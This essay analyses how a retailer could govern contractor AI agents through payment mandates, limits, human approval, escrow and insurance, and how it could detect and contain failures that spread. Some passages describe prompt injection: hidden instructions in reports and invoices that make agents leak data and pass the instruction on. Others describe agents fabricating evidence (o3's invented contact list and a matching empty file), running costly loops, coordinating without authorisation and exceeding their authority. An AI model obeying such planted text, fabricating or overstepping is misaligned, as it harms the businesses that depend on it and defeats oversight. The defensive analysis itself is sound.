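The code and conversational versions of the contract each covered roughly 1.3 squares per agent, when each agent needed two. Agents with the code version made up more of the shortfall through further deals. Agents with the conversational version proposed half as many deals, and they cited the existing contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% under the code version. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete.

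The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the contract in code, because only the code version gave the agents a structured summary to confirm. That step could explain part of the difference. A contract in ordinary language could easily include the same step, along with a list of what the contract leaves out.

### Code and natural language

Code executes exactly what the parties wrote, including their mistakes. Suppose a program pays Bidder 2 if the customs system returns "accepted" by 6 p.m. If the system goes down at 5:50, Bidder 2 loses its fee even though the form was ready. If the system accepts a form with the wrong tariff code, the program pays in full.

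A clause in ordinary language can excuse delays "outside the contractor's control". The parties should name in advance the person or model that will decide whether a slow customs system qualifies. A model is fast and cheap, but Bidder 2 could hide instructions for it in a progress report. A human arbitrator would cost more than most declarations are worth.

Wyse and colleagues expect code to do less well in volatile settings, where the parties can't foresee every outcome. A mixed contract seems most practical, with code handling the price, deadline and spending cap, and a person interpreting exceptions when enough money is at stake. The contract should specify whether the code or the written terms prevail if they conflict, though that doesn't settle whether either legally binds the owners.

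### Mandates and signed payments

The contract limits what the contractor may do. The retailer's own agent also needs limits, and a mandate records what it may spend, promise and delegate. Giving the agent a card number instead would let it spend up to the card's limit with any seller.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a signed mandate works when nobody is present to approve the purchase:

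1. The owner approves a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls, and signs an "open" mandate. It contains the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the seller signs the exact terms.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase. It includes a digital fingerprint of the seller's terms, so any later change to the price would show.
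4. The seller checks the purchase against the owner's limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment.

According to AP2, payment limits can include a budget and a list of allowed payment methods. The checks in the last step must run in ordinary code with predictable results, because the protocol treats any agent as a potential attacker. If the owner is present, they sign the closed mandate directly.

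The resulting records are evidence of what the owner authorised, but they don't show whether a declaration was correct. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so it gives contractor B no standard way to pass a $20 limit to C.

Another rule bars an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a rejection, so that it can't use one mandate for several purchases. The agent itself must follow this rule, and the agent may be the attacker, so the retailer would be safer if the payment company also kept track of which mandates were already in use.

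These systems are still changing. Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2's version number still marks it as a pre-release. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what users approved, developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

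Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, is closer to what the retailer needs. A business gives its agent a credential and sets what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The system enforces these limits at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within such limits.

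The card networks are also trying to make their schemes compatible. In August, Visa and Mastercard joined about two dozen companies in a group to standardise authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). A month later, they and Ant International agreed to work towards common principles for identifying agents (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that deciding what the software may do is becoming the most valuable role in business payments. Since card networks earn money when payments go through, a retailer should set its own limits and not just accept theirs.

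### Limits beyond spending

A spending cap doesn't prevent every costly promise, such as the onion deal in Project Vend, where the possible loss had no upper limit. A mandate should therefore cap the most the owner could owe under a contract, including penalties and cancellation fees. It should also cap the total across contracts, or an agent with a $50 limit could split a $120 job into three contracts of $40.

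Authority should shrink as it passes down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent give a subcontractor only the access its part requires, such as permission to read certain rows of a database. An attacker who takes over the translator can then reach only one invoice rather than the retailer's whole account. An agent that is competent to do a job but not to judge who else can be trusted with it could be required to get a third party's approval before passing on any access.

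An expiry date limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem. A mandate that allows $200 a day exposes the retailer to $6,000 over 30 days but $400 over two days. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task.

Revoking a mandate early works only if someone spots the problem and everyone who accepts the mandate checks that it is still valid. AP2's payment specification has no revocation procedure of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cancelling permissions automatically along the whole chain when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. That would stop new contracts but would not recall a filed declaration or release the retailer from deals already made.

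### When human approval helps

Requiring human approval lets a person refuse a bad contract before it takes effect, which is most useful when the result can't be undone. But approval takes time, and people get worse at catching bad contracts when almost all the contracts they see are fine. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes this problem, automation bias, as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past.

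Few studies have directly measured how people approve agents' contracts, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but people who see frequent needless warnings also learn to dismiss the useful ones.

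Approval is worth its cost when

chance of a serious mistake × share of mistakes the reviewer catches × loss > cost of the review.

The threshold for requiring review should depend on the possible loss, not the contract price. A $5.50 declaration for a flammable cargo may need approval while a $500 software subscription with free cancellation doesn't. Suppose a review costs $3 and 2% of contracts contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who catches 93% of those mistakes is worth paying when a mistake would cost more than about $160. If the reviewer catches 70%, the possible loss must exceed about $215, and if the reviewer clicks through and catches only 10%, it must exceed $1,500.

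Sending too many decisions to people defeats the purpose of delegating them. A rule as strict as the EAIR test's requirement for proof of legal review could make the approver spend the day reviewing sound declarations.

The agentic AI governance framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The retailer could run such an audit by slipping 20 contracts with known mistakes into the approver's queue. Catching 18 would be a good result, but an approver who catches only four needs fewer requests or better information.

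The framework dates from January 2026, and IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, summarises it as scaling human involvement with the complexity of the task. Complexity alone would be a poor guide for the retailer, because an irreversible payment can be simple. Tomašev and colleagues would instead give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate.

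For the retailer, that would leave people to approve declarations for dangerous cargo, promises with no fixed maximum, and the release of confidential documents to a new contractor. A person should also make any change to the mandate itself, because an agent that can raise its own spending cap effectively has no cap. The approver needs to see the largest possible loss under the contract and how its terms differ from the usual ones, and needs enough time to refuse without missing the shipment's deadline. If nobody answers a request, the agent should wait or choose a reversible option.

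## Escrow, collateral and insurance

Bidder 2 has promised to pay the retailer $10 if it files a wrong declaration, but the agent owns nothing, so the retailer can't collect the money from it. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. The retailer can therefore collect the $10 only if it can find the owner and the owner has the money.

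Suppose a contractor's owner is a company with $500 in the bank, and its agent is about to declare a drum of solvent. There is a 2% chance that the agent will misdeclare the drum and cause a $20,000 loss. A second check costs $50 and is worth making, because it would halve that chance and so reduce the expected loss by $200. But the owner can lose no more than its $500, so the check would save it only $5 on average, and it does better to skip the check. Raising the penalty to $1 million would not change the owner's incentive. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

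The remedy is to have someone put up money before the work starts. If the owner had to pledge $5,000 and would lose it after a misdeclaration, the check would save the owner $50 on average, enough to cover the cost of the check.

### Three ways to put money at stake

Escrow holds the retailer's payment until the work passes the acceptance test, so the contractor risks its fee. Collateral is the contractor's own money, which it loses if it fails in a specified way. Insurance is an underwriter's promise to pay for a loss in return for a premium. The premium is the expected loss plus a loading, which covers the underwriter's administration, reserves and profit.

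The table compares their overheads for a declaration that takes 30 days to confirm, assuming that tying up money costs 10% a year, the underwriter adds a 25% loading, and one filing in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 loss.

| | Amount at stake | Overhead per declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow of the fee | $5.50 | 5 cents |
| Collateral for an ordinary mistake | $10 | 8 cents |
| Insurance for an ordinary mistake | $10 | 50 cents |
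| Collateral for a disaster | $20,000 | $164 |
| Insurance for a disaster | $20,000 | $5 |

Collateral is cheaper for small, frequent losses, and insurance is cheaper for large, rare ones. A contractor with 100 unconfirmed declarations would need $1,000 in collateral to cover ordinary mistakes, but $2 million to cover a disaster on every one. An underwriter can insure all 100 with a much smaller reserve, provided they are unlikely to go wrong together.

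Escrow, collateral and insurance all depend on an honest decision about whether the job failed. Delegators in Diagon, the simulated market, underpaid for 14% of adequate work. A retailer that could seize collateral just by declaring that a job had failed would have an even stronger reason to find fault, so a third party should decide.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a procedure that combines escrow, collateral and insurance. Three of the paper's seven authors work for firms that could profit from the standard. Two are at t54.ai, an agent-payments company that hosts the standard's code, and one is at Virtuals ACP, which is named after a protocol for commerce between agents.

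The standard divides jobs into two kinds. In a fee-only job, such as making slides, the customer risks only the fee, and escrow is enough. In the other kind, the contractor needs access to the customer's funds before anyone can check the result, so the customer can also buy insurance.

In the researchers' example, a user called Andy tells his assistant agent to have $10 exchanged for Canadian dollars.

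1. The assistant offers a fee of 50 cents, payable on success. The contractor asks for $2, and the two agree. Both sign a digital fingerprint of the final terms, and every later step must refer to it.
2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The contractor asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires the contractor to pledge $1 of collateral.
4. Andy approves and pays the premium himself, and the contractor locks up its $1.
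5. The assistant signs for the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must sign too. The payment system then releases the money.
6. The contractor makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
7. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If the job passes, the contractor receives the $2 fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails, the fee returns to Andy.
8. If the policy covers the failure, Andy files a claim with his evidence, and the underwriter pays his loss up to the policy limit. The contractor may forfeit its collateral.

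If the underwriter refuses cover, Andy declines the premium, or the contractor refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. Otherwise the system cancels the job and unlocks any collateral. The agreement determines whether Andy gets any premium back.

If the contractor loses all $10 and the policy covers it in full, Andy loses only his 20-cent premium. The underwriter pays $10 and keeps the premium and the collateral, so it loses $8.80. At these prices, the underwriter breaks even before overheads only if the chance of failure is about 2.2%.

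The $1 of collateral would not deter theft. A contractor that kept the $10 and disappeared would gain $9, compared with at most $2 for doing the job. The underwriter therefore needs either to know who owns the contractor or to demand much more collateral.

Dividing jobs into two kinds also leaves some losses uncovered. Hua and colleagues put tax filing in the fee-only group, although they note elsewhere that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits and lawsuits. A customs declaration is similar. Under their classification, the retailer would get back its $5.50 fee after a wrong filing but nothing towards a $20,000 fine.

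### Testing the standard in a simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 separate jobs that put client funds at risk. The typical job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs and based its premium on the expected loss that the collateral would not cover. Users bought insurance when they expected to lose more than the premium. Contractors became less willing to take part as the collateral rose. When one refused, the user went ahead without insurance half the time.

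When the underwriter estimated risk perfectly and charged no loading, users sought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. With a 100% loading, which doubles the premium, they sought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24%. Failures also fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the loading, largely because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

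The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt with no loading and had its best result, $9,431, with a 60% loading. Hua and colleagues conclude that a premium without a loading is too low to cover large losses. But by their own formulas, an underwriter that estimates risk perfectly and charges exactly the expected loss breaks even on average. The debt probably reflects bad luck in a simulation that used one fixed random seed. An underwriter still needs a loading to absorb such bad luck.

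Wrong estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter recognised none of the risk, its premiums were so low that users sought insurance for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the test, but only because the simulated underwriter kept paying claims after its money ran out.

The simulation shows how the rules interact but not how well they would work in a real market. The researchers chose the rules of behaviour themselves and did not try to match real failure rates. They assumed that failures were independent and that contractors would not become careless once they had cover. The standard also leaves others to estimate risk, which Hua and colleagues call the bottleneck. An underwriter that accepted Bidder 1's stated 90% would have the same problem as the retailer.

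### Pricing from a record of the agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., June 2026) proposes that underwriters estimate risk from traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Underwriters would price each combination of customer, task and trace instead of charging one premium for the model, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system.

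Fixed rules first sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. The rules then give it a score:

action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution).

Irreversibility runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for permanent deletion, so an action that changes nothing always scores zero. Reach measures how much the action could affect, and attribution measures how clearly the records would show that the agent caused a loss. The method combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions and converts the result into a chance of failure. It multiplies that chance by the likely size of a claim, which depends on the customer's assets and the policy's terms.

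In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something and score zero. The repair scores 0.08 and the database update 0.62, almost entirely because the update is hard to undo. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure and a possible loss of $29,200, for an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, because it includes an extra charge for very large losses.

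Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs for customers with average assets between $2,000 and $250,000. Charging everyone the same premium missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, and pricing from traces cut that error to $569. Under the flat premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The overcharged customers would then leave, which is another instance of adverse selection.

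The fall in error is weak evidence of how the method would perform on real agents. The simulation used the same hidden chance of failure to set the loss that the method had to predict and, with some noise added, to generate the traces, so the loss was easy to predict from the traces. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, the scores predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.637, about as good as most of the self-estimates and monitoring models in earlier experiments. A flat premium is also an easy baseline to beat when customers' assets differ by a factor of more than 100.

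An expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 real traces and accepted 295 unchanged, but seeing a suggested label makes agreement easier. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning about losses for only 53.7% of the traces and partly endorsed it for the rest. Xu and colleagues write that the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts, and that nobody should use their results as final insurance rates.

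The researchers also used 1,000 real coding traces to compare ways of deciding when to stop an agent before a dangerous step. Reviewing every deletion, database change or financial action interrupted 25.7% of jobs. Reviewing only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review reduced that to 18.8%, and lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases from $5,018 to $3,069. These losses again come from the researchers' rules, but the comparison suggests that an insurer could ask for selective review instead of human approval for everything.

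The method works only for agents with a defined role, fixed tasks and limited permissions, which could include a customs agent. An agent that may do anything its owner asks has no history of comparable jobs from which to price the next one.

### When failures arrive together

An underwriter can get every individual premium right and still go bankrupt. Suppose it covers 1,000 jobs, each with a 2% chance of a $100 loss. The expected loss is $2,000 however the failures are related, but the spread around that average depends on whether the jobs fail together. The standard deviation of the total loss is

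*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of jobs, *r* is the correlation between any two of them, and *s* is the standard deviation for one job. Here *s* is $100 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $14.

| Correlation between jobs | Standard deviation, 1,000 jobs | As a share of expected loss | The same share with 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $443 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.01 | $1,468 | 73% | 70% |
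| 1 (all fail together) | $14,000 | 700% | 700% |

If the failures are independent, the underwriter will pay out more than $3,500 on fewer than one in 1,000 such portfolios. If all the jobs depend on one model and fail together, it pays nothing 98% of the time and $100,000 the other 2%, so it needs the full $100,000 available to be sure of paying. If holding its own money in reserve for a year costs 10%, the break-even premium is about $2.15 per job when failures are independent and $11.80 when the jobs fail together, although the expected loss is $2 per job in both cases.

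Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer, but a correlation of only 0.01 between losses on different policies removes most of that benefit. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets would not cover a shock that hits every customer at once, the insurer's chance of ruin is at least the chance of that shock, even with an enormous number of customers.

Such shocks could come from the model providers that agents share. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite a figure that more than 80% of deployments rely on three providers. A faulty update at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this kind of shared failure the one truly new insurance problem in AI, since hallucination and manipulated agents mostly resemble risks that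 insurers already know.

An underwriter can cap its exposure to each model, as the retailer can with its contractors. It can also pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, an insurer for insurers, but if the reinsurer covers the same model many times over, it faces the same concentration of risk. Or the underwriter can exclude failures at model providers, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The retailer would then have no cover for failures that also hit its backup contractors. The insurer would need detailed logs to prove that the provider, not the policyholder's own set-up, was at fault.

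### The insurance market in late 2026

Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, such as cyber or professional liability insurance. The industry calls this silent coverage. Insurers did not account for agents when they set the premiums, and the policyholder may learn only after a loss whether the insurer will pay.

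Some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks, while others explicitly exclude them. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes "absolute" AI exclusions in some policies for company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. A retailer that renews its policy could therefore lose cover it didn't know it had.

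Specialist cover is growing at the same time. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, a specialist backed by part of the Lloyd's market, launched AI liability cover in April 2025. Harbor, a new company that handles AI-agent risk, launched with $10 million in funding, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026).

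The closest match for the retailer is a policy that Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that it pays out after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or escaping its controls. The policy may cover money lost through unapproved transactions, the cost of correcting wrong output, and usage charges from agents stuck in a loop, like the pair that ran up $47,000 in eleven days. It may also cover claims by third parties and, where the law allows, some fines. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, presents it as a response to the spreading exclusions.

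Whether the retailer is covered would depend largely on the policy's wording. A wrong tariff code looks like inaccurate output, but it came from Bidder 2's agent, and it is unclear from the announcement whether an outside contractor's agent counts as the retailer's AI tool. The retailer should also check the deductible (the part of each loss it bears itself), any lower limits for particular losses, and whether payment depends on keeping logs or enforcing a spending cap.

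An insurance policy can cover less than its product description suggests. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They mostly had to rely on public descriptions rather than signed contracts. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they treat their count as an upper bound.

Xu and colleagues report that no history of settled insurance claims for AI agents exists yet, so they checked their loss estimates against 31 public incidents. These range from an $812 dispute over a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment system, and most did not involve AI agents. The incidents help show how large a loss can be, but not how often agents cause one.

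### Insurers as supervisors

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could do much of what a regulator does. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test agents before covering them, charge careless owners more, and refuse those who won't keep logs. It can also learn from claims across many customers. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurers taking on this role, and his co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon.

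Insurers have helped improve safety in other fields. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and lawmakers later wrote its standards into law. Insurers' records of malpractice claims helped anaesthetists find safer methods. Industrial injury rates in the United States fell by half between 1926 and 1945, while insurers were inspecting workplaces. But insurers were not solely responsible for that decline, because by then the law had clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory, and machinery was also improving.

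The lack of data is a bigger obstacle for agents than it was for electrical equipment, because an owner can replace an agent's model overnight, while a safe fuse stays much the same for years. Trout and colleagues accept that claims records will always lag behind the technology and propose supplementing them with performance tests. Tests could work for common failures, but to be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in 1,000 filings, an insurer would need about 3,000 test filings without one. At $2 an attempt and $10 for a broker to check each result, the test would cost $36,000, and the insurer would have to repeat it after a major update. An insurer could afford that for a contractor with thousands of customers, but not for a small contractor.

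Insurance can also make owners less careful, which is moral hazard in its original sense. The owner that would skip a $50 check on a drum of solvent still has no reason to make it under full insurance, unless the insurer notices the check and lowers the premium by at least $50. A $5,000 deductible would restore the incentive, but only if the owner has $5,000. The insurer could instead make the check a condition of cover and use traces to confirm it. The retailer may also become less careful once it has cover, for example by sending an agent dangerous cargo that it used to give to a human broker.

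Insurers may be overestimating how well their customers manage these risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that insurers are already watching closely.

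Private insurers can't fully cover the largest disasters. Trout and colleagues expect the market to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and they look to governments for most of the cover above that. They point out that when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, construction projects halted and airlines were grounded until governments stepped in. An insurer also has no financial stake in preventing the disasters it excludes, so it can't replace a public regulator for the failures that would hurt the most people.

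Insurers seem most useful for supervising narrow, repetitive work with good logs and moderate losses, which could include customs filing. But they supervise only the owners that buy cover, and the owner with $500 in the bank has the least reason to buy it because it has little to protect. Some proposals would make insurance compulsory by law. Without such a law, the retailer or the marketplace can still require it by rejecting any contractor that can't prove it has at least $20,000 of cover for the kind of filing it wants to do.

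## Detecting failures and stopping their spread

Insurance pays for a loss after it happens, but detecting a failure early can keep the loss small. This is because one agent's mistake can do most of its damage further down the delegation chain or in later jobs.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, classifies such failures. It distinguishes three settings by how much control the agents' owners share. One organisation may run every agent, several may accept common rules (as on a marketplace), or strangers' agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can shut down its own agents, but it needs the marketplace's help to stop someone else's, and on the open internet there may be nobody to ask.

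Failures between agents fall into four groups: misunderstandings; errors and attacks that spread; conflicts of interest, such as collusion; and damage to something the agents share, such as a market. Reid and colleagues separately list failures of supervision, such as reviewers receiving more requests than they can read.

### How one failure becomes many

Suppose a translation agent leaves the words "contains lithium batteries" out of an invoice. The agent that chooses the tariff code has no reason to doubt the text, and the next agent copies the code into the form, so the retailer declares a dangerous shipment as harmless. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

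Agents can also spread an error until they all treat it as fact. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

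A retry can repeat a payment. The retailer's agent pays $5.50, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent pays again. Ordinary payment software avoids this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the recipient can ignore a repeat. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. But an agent might retry by writing a new request with a new number, or by sending the money another way, and the recipient may then not recognize the repeat.

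Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, studied 147 failures on a platform where agents write and test software. They report no duplicate payments, but they found effects that outlasted the attempt that caused them. The platform kept one service's event log outside the area it cleaned between attempts, so 21 events built up in the log over four hours and six runs of the same check. A test that expected one event found three because it also counted events from earlier runs, so the component could not pass however good its code was.

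The platform could discard changes to its working files after a failed attempt. It could not undo software installations, database writes, automatic scripts or paid calls to model providers, or recognise when they were repeated. It prevented repeats only of recovery actions, which its developers had listed in advance. Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger that would identify every effect by its content, so that a system retrying a task could recognise work already done, but they have not built it.

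The retailer could assign a payment number to each declaration before any agent starts work, and have the payment company accept only one payment per number. Content alone would be a poor identifier, because two legitimate payments can be identical, as when the retailer pays the same contractor $5.50 for each of two shipments.

A runaway loop can consist entirely of successful steps. An agent on the same platform made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person stopped it. Because every call succeeded, an alarm based on error rates could not detect the loop.

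An attacker can make a failure spread on purpose. For example, they might hide text in an invoice instructing the agent that reads it to send the retailer's price list to an outside address and to copy the same instruction into its output. The next agent then receives the instruction from a contractor it already works with. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, but in one test security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and accept messages from an attacker. Supervisors should also not assume that agents designed to be isolated really are, since agents under test at OpenAI coordinated without authorisation in July 2026.

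Finally, many agents reacting to the same signal can cause a failure even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose Bidder 2's rating drops and 500 retailers' agents switch to the next contractor within minutes. That contractor takes on too much work and misses its deadlines, so its rating drops too and the agents move on again.

### How much of the classification rests on evidence

The evidence that Reid and colleagues cite is generally stronger for the risks than for the controls.

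| Failure | Support for the risk | Proposed control | Support for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors passed along a chain | Experiments and incidents | Fixed forms at each handover | One study and engineers' experience |
| Malicious instructions passed on | Attacks in tests, attempts in public | Filtering messages, limiting permissions | Mostly established security practice |
| Agents using up a shared resource | Simulations | Enforced quotas | Research on human institutions |
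| Many agents reacting to one signal | The 2010 Flash Crash in US shares | Delays and circuit breakers | Theory and comparison with stock markets |
| A few agents gaining control of registries or ratings | Mostly theory | Ceilings or redistribution | Analysis |

The Flash Crash briefly cut share values by about $1 trillion. Automated trading contributed to it, but language-model agents did not yet exist. Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few deliberately connect their agents to other companies' agents, so there is little experience of failures that spread between companies. Companies also have little reason to publish failures they catch themselves. Reid and colleagues describe their controls as options that could work in principle and leave each organisation to choose among them.

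### Signs that something is wrong

An acceptance test at each handover can catch an error before the next agent builds on it. If the translator must fill in a field for dangerous goods with "yes", "no" or "not stated", the next agent can stop and ask when the field is blank. Software can also reject impossible values, such as a weight of four tonnes for a chair. The contract still has to define the terms used in the fields, because one company may use "deadline" for the time of filing and another for the time the goods arrive.

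Another signal is a gap between forecasts and results. Suppose Bidder 2 switches to a cheaper model and its success rate drops from 80% to 60%. If the retailer sets an alarm for eight or more failures in 20 jobs, it has only a 58% chance of catching the drop, and about a 3% chance of wrongly flagging a contractor that still succeeds 80% of the time. With 50 jobs and a threshold of 16 failures, the chance of catching the drop is 90% and the chance of a false alarm is about the same as before. But waiting for these results takes a long time if customs needs a month to correct a tariff code, so a jump in costs may be the first sign that a contractor has changed something.

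The rate of spending can reveal a loop long before the total looks alarming. The two agents that ran up $47,000 in eleven days spent about $178 an hour on average. At that rate, an alarm set at $500 a day would have sounded within three hours. The supervisor also needs a measure of progress, because a cheap loop can run for a long time without setting off a spending alarm. The platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied now stops an agent after four identical tool calls. It also checks whether a file's contents have changed, so an agent can reread a file it has edited without being stopped.

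Unusual partners and prices are weaker signs. A contractor that registered yesterday may be honest, and a very low price may be an introductory offer. Several unusual signs together deserve more attention, for instance if an agent that normally signs four contracts a day signs 40 with new contractors. A marketplace operator can also detect patterns that no single buyer can, such as the same unknown payee appearing in the accounts of 30 retailers on one morning.

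The other party to a contract may notice a failure first. A translator may receive the same order twice, or a customs office may see the same mistake repeatedly. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require members to share incident reports. Each report should carry the contract number and go to someone who can pause work. Because a competitor could file false reports, a single report should lead to a check or a short pause, not a penalty.

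### False alarms and missed failures

A more sensitive alarm catches more failures but interrupts more good work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 declarations contain a serious mistake, checking an alarm costs $20, and a missed mistake costs $300.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 55% |
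| Cost of checking alarms | $1,340 | $440 |
| Cost of missed mistakes | $600 | $2,400 |
| Total | $1,940 | $2,840 |

The sensitive alarm is cheaper here, even though nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false. The strict alarm would be cheaper if a missed mistake cost less than $150. When mistakes are rarer, a larger share of either alarm's warnings are false. With only two mistakes in 1,000 declarations, about one in 29 of the sensitive alarm's warnings would be real, and the people checking them might stop taking them seriously.

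The retailer could also run two sensitive alarms and act only when both sound. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 16 of the 20 mistakes with only two or three false alarms, and the total cost would fall to about $1,500. But real signals are often correlated. For example, a new contractor is also likely to charge an unusual price, so checking for both may add little.

An alarm that blocks work automatically can do more harm than one that alerts a person to review it. Shaikh and colleagues found twelve incidents in which the platform's checks blocked correct work. In the worst, a wrong diagnosis barred an agent from the file that contained the fault, and the agent used 107 turns without getting any change accepted.

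In another case, an alarm was meant to stop agents that were making no progress. It measured progress by the name of the failed check, which stayed the same however many faults the agent had fixed. The alarm therefore classified every repair as stuck by the third round, and a run that had completed all six of its components ended with three. Each time the platform starts, it now tests 13 of its checks against work known to be correct, and it won't run if any check rejects that work.

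These findings come from one platform, and the team that built it diagnosed the failures. The team also enforced unusually many rules, which gave it more opportunities to block good work. The incidents show that such failures happen, but not how common they are elsewhere or how well the proposed remedies work.

### Stopping the damage

Suppose a bad model update leads Bidder 2 to describe flammable paint as water-based. When the retailer's alarm sounds at noon, Bidder 2 has 60 of the retailer's declarations. It has filed 20, drafted another 15 and not started the other 25.

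The retailer should first pause new commitments to Bidder 2 and tell it to hold the drafts. A pause of an hour or two does little harm if the alarm is false, so software can impose it without waiting for a person. The pause should at first cover only the suspect contractor or type of job, because stopping every agent might also stop the one arranging safe storage for the paint.

Next, the retailer can stop outgoing payments and ask the escrow holder to keep the fees for the 20 filed declarations until customs has checked those declarations. This works only for money that hasn't been paid out, because the payer usually can't recall a stablecoin payment. The escrow holder should ask for evidence before it extends the hold.

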